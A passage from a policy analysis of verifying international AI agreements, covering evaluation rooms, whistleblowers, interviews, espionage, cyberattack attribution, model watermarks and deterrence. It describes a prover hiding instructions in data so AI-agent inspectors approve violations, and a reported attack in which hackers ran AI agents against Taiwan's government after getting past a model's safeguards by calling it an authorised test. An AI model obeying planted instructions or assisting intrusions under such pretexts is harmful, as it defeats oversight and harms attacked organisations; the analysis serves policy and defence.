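*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains how a neutral data centre, like those the UN's scientific advisers suggest, could do the sensitive calculations. The prover's data centre would produce hashes, using either security features already in its chips or new network devices. The neutral centre would then check the underlying data and reveal only the result.

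Harack and colleagues, in a study led from Oxford, analyse possible agreements under four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think the network devices might take as little as several months, though the cost and difficulty of using them everywhere are still unknown. They also call for a realistic plan for building the neutral centre. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years.

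One neutral centre is easier to guard than a hundred evaluation rooms. But the prover would have to send its most valuable data there, at least in encrypted form, and a single break-in could expose several countries' models. If hacking is easy, separate rooms seem safer for routine checks because the data never leave their owner's building. The neutral centre might be more useful for occasional tests of an important new model.

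### Is the evaluation room the weakest part?

The tap does one simple job, while the computers in the evaluation room must run large models and whatever screening software the two sides agree on. More complicated software gives an attacker more flaws to exploit. These computers also handle model weights and customers' data in readable form.

Cankaya would reduce the danger by dividing the work. A small, carefully checked computer sends the calculation to ordinary AI chips without the prover's claimed answer, then compares their result with that answer. A sabotaged chip therefore can't just return the expected answer.

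A dishonest prover could still submit a file designed to take over the computers that read it. Checking many rules also requires judgment, such as deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan an attack. Cankaya suggests using AI agents as inspectors, but the prover might hide instructions in the data telling the agent to approve it. The prover owns one of the three computers, so it has to fool only the other two. If both use the same AI model as their inspector, the same instructions may fool them both.

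The verifier could attack the room too. The verifier's computer could disagree with the others whenever a chosen bit of secret data was a 1, and the failed audit would reveal that bit. Cankaya proposes a limit on how many faults the prover will tolerate. Suppose the room produces one verdict a day and the limit is one fault a month. The date of the fault can reveal about five bits, so stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take more than four years. If the room instead produced separate verdicts on 3,000 samples a day, one fault could reveal 16 bits and the theft would take 16 months. So the room should combine each day's results into one verdict, and the prover should change its keys regularly.

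These problems look manageable for a room of perhaps three server racks under constant guard, but they make the room the part that most needs independent testing. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data, could eventually replace the room. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a hundred chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for random sampling, but these proofs do not yet reproduce AI chips' rounding exactly.

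### Chips outside the monitored network

The taps and the evaluation room can't reveal anything about a building the verifier doesn't know exists. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips out of their design. Finding those chips would require chip registries and inspectors, and the registries would start out missing many of the chips already in use. If a state could put 2,300 chips in unlisted buildings, it would have little reason to risk attacking the taps.

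## What can whistleblowers, interviews and spies reveal?

A government that hides 2,300 chips in unlisted buildings still needs people to buy the chips, wire the buildings and train the model, and any of them might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases three of its six verification layers on this. In a whistleblower programme, employees deliberately report violations to the verifier. In interviews, they may reveal a violation by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. The third layer is national intelligence, which doesn't require the other side's consent. Governments recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers.

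Whistleblowing, interviews and spying need no new hardware, so governments could start quickly. People are also the best source of evidence where there is little hardware to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is far too little for outsiders to detect reliably.

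Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

### How could an insider report safely?

Ordinary encrypted channels protect a message while it travels between two devices. Tor, for example, sends it through a chain of computers to hide who is talking to whom. This doesn't help an employee whose phone already contains spyware, which can record the words as the employee types them. A camera above the desk can do the same. If hacking is easy, an employee in a closely watched project has to assume that the state is using one or the other.

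Meeting in person avoids the employee's devices. The verifier would guard a small building near the employer's offices, where employees would go to talk. Anyone who chose to visit would attract suspicion, so the agreement would require the employer to send all relevant staff regularly, for visits of equal length whether or not they had a secret data centre to report. Monthly 15-minute visits by 500 people would take 125 hours, less than one interviewer's working month. The verifier would have to be more selective at suppliers such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

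Some employees will have seen part of a violation without recognising it. An engineer might know that a project used 4,000 chips in March, but not that the government declared 2,000. During the visit, employees can therefore read their employer's declarations on a computer in the guarded building. Representatives of both sides supervise the room, but neither can see the screen. The verifier takes only a hash, to confirm that the employee saw the same declarations that the employer submitted elsewhere. Both sides agree on the questions in advance, so employees can warn their employer if the verifier tries to learn trade secrets.

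The employer might send impostors. The verifier can check visitors against published research and test whether they know what their job requires. An impostor could also report the deception.

An inspection prompted by a tip can endanger the informant. If inspectors arrive at a secret site the day after 20 people visited, the state has 20 suspects. Waiting until all 500 have visited would raise that number to 500, but a three-month training run may by then be a month closer to finishing. Frequent random inspections would ease this problem, because the state could not tell which ones followed a tip.

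Reporting can also bring whistleblowers serious harm. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation and at least 13% received death threats. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although few of these people could have claimed an official reward.

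Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does, at 10–30%. This could work against a company, but a government that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so the other members would probably have to fund the rewards. The draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A 1949 American law set a Cold War precedent by letting in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. Scher and colleagues leave rewards optional because governments might see them as payment for disloyalty.

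Rewards and asylum attract liars too. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used it in 2003 to argue for invading Iraq, although CIA officers had never questioned him.

### How many people can keep a secret?

If n insiders each have an independent probability p of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is

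1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Insiders who understand the violation | Chance that each one reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |

Five hundred is a realistic number of contributors for a frontier model. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

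But insiders do not decide independently whether to talk, and a competent government would try to influence them all at once, for example by choosing people for their loyalty. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, and the people still willing to do it would probably be the least likely to object. If the first person to talk goes to prison, fear makes the rest less likely to follow.

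Suppose there is a 50% chance that vetting and fear have worked, so that each of 500 insiders has only a 0.01% chance of reporting. If they have failed, each insider has a 1.99% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 99% to 52%. Another 500 insiders would raise it only to 55%, because they would be under the same pressure.

The government can also divide the work so that few people understand what it is for. If only 20 of the 500 know that the project breaks the treaty, the last row of the table applies. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that strict compartments slow research, so the threat of whistleblowers can hold back a secret project even if nobody reports it.

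AI could remove many of the witnesses. If AI agents replaced 450 of the 500 staff, the chance of a report would fall to 39% even if each remaining person had an independent 1% chance of reporting. But people would probably still build the data centres, repair them and approve the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this training, but whoever removed it would be another potential witness. Scher adds that monitoring AI agents closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely, though AI agents are much easier to copy and hide.

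### Three secrets that came out

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many at Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Most knew only a cover story or a small part of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, Vladimir Pasechnik became the first senior insider to expose the programme. He directed a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain while on a business trip to France. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992.

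Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, took about 60 photographs inside the underground plant that made plutonium for weapons, then left Israel and gave them to the *Sunday Times*. The newspaper reported in 1986 that the plant had been running for about 20 years and that 150 of the site's 2,700 employees could enter it. American scientists had visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant. Foreign governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's evidence suggested a much larger arsenal than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him days before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

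In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Construction had begun about two years earlier, but the centrifuge programme behind it dated from 1985. The group wrongly described the site as a fuel factory. That December, outside analysts used satellite images to identify it as a uranium enrichment plant. American agencies reportedly already knew about the site. The group credited its own sources in Iran, but some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information.

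Dimona gives a very rough check on the arithmetic. If 150 people had access for 20 years, there was one public disclosure in 3,000 person-years. At that rate, 500 insiders would have a 15% chance of producing a disclosure in a year and a 4% chance during a 90-day training run. One case can't establish a rate, and Dimona is famous because somebody talked, so better-kept secrets may have lower rates. The estimate could also be too low, because Vanunu had no guarded building to visit and no promise of asylum, and because it leaves out anyone who spoke privately to a foreign agency. Even so, a 1% chance per person looks optimistic for a project that lasts only a few months.

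The speed of reporting is also a problem. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two thirds of whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fast enough to expose a weapons stockpile but perhaps not a single training run. Half of them first told someone inside their own organisation, which in a secret state project would warn the violator. The sample includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, so it can't show how many stayed silent.

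### What can interviews add?

Interviewers can look for a hidden project without waiting for a volunteer. They can question colleagues separately about ordinary details, such as which cluster broke down in May or who attended a planning meeting, and compare the answers. A group hiding a project has to agree on a false version of all these details and remember it. There are also few enough experts to make this practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Ten interviewers could see each researcher for an hour every year if they each held two or three interviews per working day.

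Getting people to speak freely is harder. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but that official could also frighten the researcher into silence. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq. In January 2003 their leader, Hans Blix, reported that the roughly 11 people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the offices of the government's monitoring directorate. Like Iraq's earlier obstruction of inspectors, this reluctance turned out to be poor evidence that the country was hiding weapons.

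Lie detectors would not solve this, because they flag too many innocent people. The US National Research Council illustrated the problem in 2003 with a hypothetical agency of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend better lie detection, because governments could abuse it.

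### What protects AI workers now?

AI companies have discouraged staff from speaking out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that most American laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers AI workers worry about are not illegal.

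California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a developer's violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so it would not protect an electrician who noticed an undeclared cluster.

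The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. New York protects some reports of danger as well as reports of crime. Its attorney general urged AI workers in September to use the state's anonymous portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

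The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which senators from both parties introduced that May. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger falls short of the catastrophic scale that California requires. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups among the bill's supporters. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered a similar text, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August.

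It is hard to tell how much AI workers use these channels. California's attorney general has to publish anonymised information about the reports each year from January 2027, which should give a first indication.

All these laws protect workers mainly from their employers. Someone who tells foreign inspectors about a secret government project may be committing espionage, the crime Israel's courts convicted Vanunu of. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make members legalise such reports, cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid them, and count mistreatment of a whistleblower as a violation in itself. But a government secretly breaking the rest of the treaty may break these rules too.

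The online portals also depend on the security of the reporter's device and the regulator's server. A regulator should keep informants' names off its network, or avoid learning them at all, even though nothing suggests that October's reported break-in at the European Commission reached the whistleblower channel.

### Spying when every computer leaks

Easy hacking puts a spy's sources at risk. From 2010 to 2012, China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 CIA informants, according to the *New York Times*. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed the informants or China had hacked the agency's covert messaging system. An agency can avoid using a messaging system by meeting its informants in person, but it also has to keep their names out of its files.

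Easy hacking also exposes the violator. A secret AI project can disconnect its chips from the internet, but its suppliers, banks and electricians will still use ordinary computers. An agency that breaks into these may find payments for cooling equipment or a sudden effort to hire people who can train large models. Scher suggests looking for such financial traces as well as recruiting informants. Easy hacking probably hurts individual informants more than agencies, because an agency can try many machines, while an informant can lose everything if one phone is compromised.

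Countries with weak intelligence services could benefit too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a third country might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, because each has strong reasons to catch the other cheating. The IAEA already relies on its members' intelligence and has often learned of violations from national agencies.

A stolen file may be a fake. A third country that wanted to wreck an agreement could plant a false training log on an honest state's computers for a rival's spies to find. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The forgers made clumsy mistakes, including outdated names of officials, that an AI model could help a forger avoid today. An agency should therefore treat a stolen file as a reason to look for something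 a hacker could not have created, such as a building full of chips.

Iran's nuclear archive shows how physical evidence can support stolen documents. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a ton of papers and discs. Iran dismissed the archive as fake, but the IAEA later took samples at several places Iran had never declared and found particles of processed uranium, which were much harder to dismiss.

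Intelligence agencies often cannot publish what they have found. If they show a stolen document, the violator may work out which computer they entered or which person copied it. If the information came from an ally, they usually need that ally's permission to pass it on. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States raised his evidence with Moscow privately, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Most other members of the treaty heard nothing about it at the time.

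An agency could instead give inspectors only an address. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give them access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But its executive council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, and the United States and China would both be founding members. As written, the treaty would let either country block an inspection of its own territory.

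## Can naming the culprit deter theft and cheating that cannot be blocked?

An intelligence agency that finds out who stole a model's weights cannot get them back, but its government can punish the thief. Other governments may then decide that stealing the next model isn't worth the trouble. This deterrence depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack or violation. Inspectors who find a forged log in a data centre also need attribution, to tell whether the owner forged it or an outsider did so to frame the owner.

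### How investigators identify a hacker

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) drew on interviews with investigators at security companies and government agencies. They describe three levels of questions about an attack: how the intruder got in, what kind of operation it was, and who ordered it and why.

Investigators usually start with technical traces. They compare the internet addresses the intruder used, the programs it left behind and the order of its actions with those from earlier break-ins. Attackers often reuse servers and code to save money. The spying program Duqu, for example, shared rare code with Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, so researchers were fairly sure that the same people wrote both. Working hours can also help identify attackers. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking in 2014, its evidence included the fact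 that they switched servers off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.

A careful attacker can fake most of these clues, so investigators also try to identify a person behind the operation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy" through website registrations to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs from a folder named "office", and details in them matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

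Governments can draw on evidence that companies lack. After intruders copied files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in the late 1990s, American investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted messages, human informants and overhead pictures of suspect buildings, and attributed the operation to Russia with reasonable certainty. Motive and means also narrow the list of suspects, since few organisations would both want a one-terabyte model and have the chips to run it.

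Investigators are usually surer of how an intruder got in than of who gave the order, so Rid and Buchanan want them to state their degree of confidence. Identifying the culprit reliably also takes skilled people and time, and a government may have to decide what to do before the investigators have finished.

### Knowing, convincing and punishing

A government that knows the culprit still has to convince others. When hackers leaked confidential emails from Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States blamed North Korea, but outside specialists remained sceptical until the FBI released more evidence. Publishing details lets others check the accusation and improve their own defences, but it risks exposing the source of the evidence. American and Chinese researchers who worked on this problem with the Carnegie Endowment found that their countries disagree even about how their dispute began and how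 to settle it.

A government that identifies an intruder may still not know what the intruder intended, and so what to punish. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* points out that hacking operations have several stages and can serve several purposes, which makes it hard to judge how culpable the attacker is. For example, an intruder inside an AI laboratory might be there to copy weights, alter training records or prepare to destroy equipment.

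Finally, the government needs a penalty that hurts the culprit. In the Sony case, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea and settled for largely symbolic sanctions, according to *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017).

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* notes that an attacker cannot be confident of staying hidden. A thief might therefore hold back even if its victim would have struggled to identify it.

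### How attackers hide behind one another

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees imperfect evidence, which may raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong culprit. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough who attacked. An attacker goes ahead if the benefit outweighs the extra risk of retaliation that attacking brings.

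A small example shows what follows. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure, and two rivals, A and B, get equally many chances to steal from its laboratories. Evidence implicating A turns up after 80% of A's thefts and also after 20% of B's. If A uses a share a of its chances and B uses a share b, the probability that A is guilty when this evidence turns up is

0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b).

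This reaches 75% when a = 0.75b. If B steals at 40% of its chances, A can steal at just under 30% of its own without facing retaliation. If B doubles its rate to 80%, A's limit also doubles, to 60%. B's extra thefts make A less suspect, even though A is no better at hiding. A government that watches only its most aggressive rival therefore encourages the others, and their attacks give that rival more cover.

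Doubt about who was responsible may have prevented retaliation in the early 2000s, when hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains the lack of retaliation this way. Investigators had traced the attacks to addresses in China, but China's reputation for hacking also makes Chinese computers useful to other attackers who want to hide their identity.

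Better attribution does not always help the defender.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It detects more attacks whose culprit is clear | Stronger | The culprit faces more retaliation, and nobody else becomes harder to identify |
| It has fewer false alarms | Stronger | Each alarm is better evidence of guilt |
| It detects more attacks and identifies culprits as well as before | Stronger | An alarm is more likely to be real |
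| It misses attacks that it would not have punished anyway | Stronger | Those attacks no longer confuse the evidence about other suspects |
| It detects more attacks whose culprit is unclear | Can be weaker | The new cases make every suspect less certain |
| It finds conclusive proof after some attacks | Can be weaker | Ordinary evidence looks doubtful when the proof is missing |

The last row is the most surprising, and Baliga and colleagues illustrate it with an example that has one attacker. Ordinary evidence appears after three quarters of attacks, and also a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. The defender retaliates if it is at least 50% sure, and the attacker uses 25% of its opportunities to attack. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. When the ordinary evidence appears without the code,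 the defender now suspects a false alarm and hesitates, so the attacker uses 33% of its opportunities. This happens only if the attacker knows what the defender has learned, and a secret improvement cannot make the defender worse off.

The defender does better if it can commit to a policy of retaliation in advance, although the best policy may be milder when the evidence is very ambiguous. Having a mild penalty available can backfire, because the defender may choose it when it would otherwise have used a severe one. For example, a government that can always indict a few foreign officers may never impose a penalty that costs their employer money.

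### Culprits who do not mind the blame

Baliga and colleagues assume that retaliating against a known culprit is worthwhile. Edwards and colleagues drop that assumption. In their "blame game", blame hurts some attackers and not others, and the victim may not know which kind it faces. Let g be the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C its cost from blaming an invulnerable one, and n its cost from staying silent. A victim that is unsure should blame the attacker if the chance that it is vulnerable exceeds

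(C − n) / (g + C).

With g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, the threshold is 50%. If the public is furious about the theft and n, the harm to the government from staying silent, rises to 4, the threshold falls to 20%. Public anger can therefore push a government into an accusation that will probably achieve nothing.

A vulnerable attacker weighs its gain against the harm it would suffer if blamed. Suppose stolen weights are worth 20 to a thief, and it would lose 50 if blamed. If the victim is too unsure to accuse anyone on a guess, the thief should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the victim knows enough to blame it. If the weights are worth 60, even certain blame will not stop the thief. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's forensics. Edwards and colleagues conclude that improving attribution rarely deters anyone, and that a victim does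 better to reduce the thief's gain or increase the thief's loss.

The numbers are only illustrations, since no government can measure these costs. Rid and Buchanan harshly criticized the "faux-precision" of an earlier model of cyber conflict by Robert Axelrod, who also worked on the blame game. The blame game is still useful for showing which costs and beliefs a victim should consider before accusing anyone.

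### What happened after the accusations

The record is mixed. The first two cases below come from Rid and Buchanan.

| Public action | What followed |
|---|---|
| The security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking group in February 2013 | The group stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after the exposure |
| Kaspersky, another security company, exposed the NetTraveler spying campaign in June 2013 | The hackers moved their servers to Hong Kong and carried on |
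| The United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and the two countries agreed in September 2015 not to steal secrets for their companies | Chinese commercial hacking fell steeply by 2016, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement |
| The United States imposed sanctions on North Korea in January 2015 over Sony | North Korea kept hacking, and in February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit |
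| The United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions in December 2016 over election hacking | In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage worldwide |

The Chinese case is the best evidence that accusations can work, but it is hard to interpret. FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reported that break-ins by Chinese groups fell by about 90% over two years. The fall began around mid-2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the agreement. But China was also reorganising its army and cracking down on corruption, and its remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. Edwards and colleagues thought the indictments had little effect on the officers or their government, but suggested that China might have feared embarrassment.

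Exposure can also disrupt an operation without frightening anyone. Two other spying campaigns disappeared after Kaspersky described them, even though the company had not named a suspected country. The spies probably left because their tools and servers had become useless. Exposure will be less disruptive as AI makes replacements cheaper to build.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that deterrence works better against large attacks than small ones. A large attack needs more preparation and leaves more clues, and the victim has more reason to investigate and retaliate. Small attacks seldom justify that effort. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports, for example, that Taiwan's government networks logged 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025. The pattern of many small attacks and few of the most destructive ones fits Lindsay's argument fairly well, although governments may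 have avoided the latter for other reasons.

Frontier weights are valuable enough that their theft would justify a thorough investigation. But copying them damages nothing, so the laboratory may never notice the theft. The deterrence Lindsay describes therefore protects better against someone who shuts down a data centre than against someone who quietly copies its files.

### Why is espionage so hard to deter?

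Governments spy on each other and expect to be spied on. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen personal data on 21.5 million people from the agency that handles federal employees' records, and officials linked the hackers to China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. No treaty clearly bans peacetime espionage, and a government that demanded harsh penalties for it would invite the same penalties for its own spying.

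The United States has tried to distinguish ordinary espionage from stealing secrets to help companies, which it says it does not do. The 2015 agreement with China covered only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage. Stolen model weights could serve both purposes, since the same file could help a Chinese company sell a chatbot and help an intelligence agency find flaws in foreign networks. If the agency stole the weights and did not share them with companies, China could call the theft ordinary espionage.

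Retaliating in kind would not achieve much either. American spies would gain little from stealing the weights of Moonshot's best open model, since anyone can download them. The United States could instead threaten economic penalties or sabotage, though sabotage carries a much greater risk of escalation. An AI agreement might help by banning all theft of weights and setting the penalty in advance, so that members could no longer dispute which kind of spying a theft was.

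### What AI changes

In early July 2026, hackers attacked the Taiwanese government with a tool that ran up to eight AI agents over four days. According to Lee, the tool mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Someone had built the tool from two freely available agent frameworks and got around the AI model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test. The Israeli security company Dream analysed the tool but could not tell which model it used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it.

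Attacks run by AI agents remove many of the clues that investigators have relied on. The agents do not take the daily breaks that can hint at an attacker's time zone, and they can write code without a programmer's habits or native slang. If several groups use the same model, their tools may look alike. Skill is also becoming a weaker clue. Very few governments could have built and tested Stuxnet, as Rid and Buchanan noted, but a small criminal group can now rent or download much of the expertise for an ordinary break-in.

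A hacker who runs an open model on private machines also leaves no record with the developer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It could investigate because the hackers' instructions had passed through its own service. Lee adds that the Chinese companies behind popular open models do not report criminal use of their products. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks after starting to use DeepSeek and other open models.

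False flags will probably get better too. Before the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, Russian military hackers disguised an attack as North Korean. Kaspersky found that they had copied a hidden record of the tools used to build North Korean malware, and that it did not match the tools they had used themselves. Attackers could have an AI agent check for mistakes like this before they release their malware. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers prefer to imitate a rival that is aggressive and easy to identify, so evidence against an obvious suspect deserves extra scrutiny.

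AI also helps investigators who are short of skill and time, because agents can take malware apart, compare it with thousands of old samples and search months of logs. Attacking agents may also be easy to notice, and each one can leave a long trail of commands. A group that still relies on people and rented servers remains exposed. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind two platforms run by a contractor group whose parent company had worked for China's security ministry and army. But the group had been active since May 2018, so attribution had not stopped it for eight years.

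Technical traces will probably become less reliable than other intelligence. Easy hacking may improve that other intelligence, because investigators can hack the suspects. In 2018, Dutch newspapers reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in their corridor. A picture of a known officer at the keyboard is much better evidence than an internet address. Files copied from the network would be weaker evidence than the picture, since a rival could have planted them.

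### Could a stolen model give itself away?

A laboratory can hide a marker in a model by training it to give unusual answers to secret questions. If someone else's model gives the same answers to many of those questions, it is probably a copy. Jiashu Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 that such markers can survive further training of the copied model.

Planted markers can provide very strong statistical evidence. Suppose a laboratory plants 50 secret questions in its model as markers, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of matching each answer. Even if a thief's further training erases 40 of the markers, the chance that an unrelated model would match ten or more is about one in 10²⁰, provided the matches are independent. An ordinary distilled model would usually not match the markers because its developer never asked the secret questions, so they could also help distinguish stolen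 weights from the copying that US agencies alleged in September.

Accidental markers have already exposed a copied AI model. In 2024 a group including Stanford students released a model that could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo strips. A Chinese team had trained its own model to do this using unpublished scans, and it recognised both the ability and the mistakes in the group's model. Two of the students apologised and the group withdrew the model. The Chinese team had already published its model's weights, so the group could copy the model without stealing them.

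A less clear case followed in July 2025, when an anonymous group compared statistical patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it, and other researchers questioned whether the method could tell a copy from a similar model. A laboratory that wants to persuade a court or a foreign government should therefore deposit a dated fingerprint of its secret questions and answers before it releases the model. Without that record, it could look for odd answers in a rival's model and claim afterwards to have planted them. It should also keep the list offline, since a hacker who stole it could train an innocent company's model to give the same answers.

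A marker identifies the stolen model but not the thief, because the thief may have sold the file or posted it online. A laboratory could find out where the leak occurred by putting a different marker in the copies at each site. Investigators also need to be able to query the suspect model. That is easy if a company offers it to the public, but an intelligence agency that uses stolen weights on a closed network can keep them from reaching it. Baliga and colleagues' warning applies here too. If governments come to expect a marker in every stolen model, a thief who removes it may look innocent.

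### What would the penalty be?

A thief keeps its gain after being caught, as does a government that has finished a forbidden training run. If the weights are worth $2 billion to the thief and the chance of punishment is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion to deter the theft. Indicting a few officers who never travel abroad is a far smaller penalty.

Courts can punish people within their reach. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The United States can punish a foreign company by freezing its assets, banning its services or cutting off its supplies. A law signed in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners responsible for significant thefts of American trade secrets. This requirement is close to the advance commitment that Baliga and colleagues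 recommend, although the president can waive the sanctions.

Cutting off supplies can be a severe punishment. In October 2018 the United States stopped its companies from selling equipment to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-maker accused of using secrets stolen from Micron. Foreign engineers left the factory, and its plans for mass production stalled. A similar ban could hurt an AI company that depended on American chips or cloud services. But a government cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. The United States licenses Nvidia's H200 case by case, so it could at least threaten to refuse those licences.

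Punishment may also come late. A stolen model usually loses its lead within months, but the indictment of the five Chinese officers came 15 months after Mandiant exposed their unit. By then a government may prefer a trade deal to a fight over an outdated model, and a thief who expects this has less to fear. Acting faster risks punishing the wrong company. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024, more than five years after the ban. A government could first suspend chip licences, which it can restore, and save permanent bans for cases where independent investigators have examined the evidence.

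## Does easier sabotage restrain rival AI projects or make conflict more likely?

A government that can break into a rival's data centre could wreck an AI project before it finishes, whereas punishment usually comes after a theft or a forbidden training run has succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such sabotage could keep the great powers from racing to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

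### How MAIM is supposed to work

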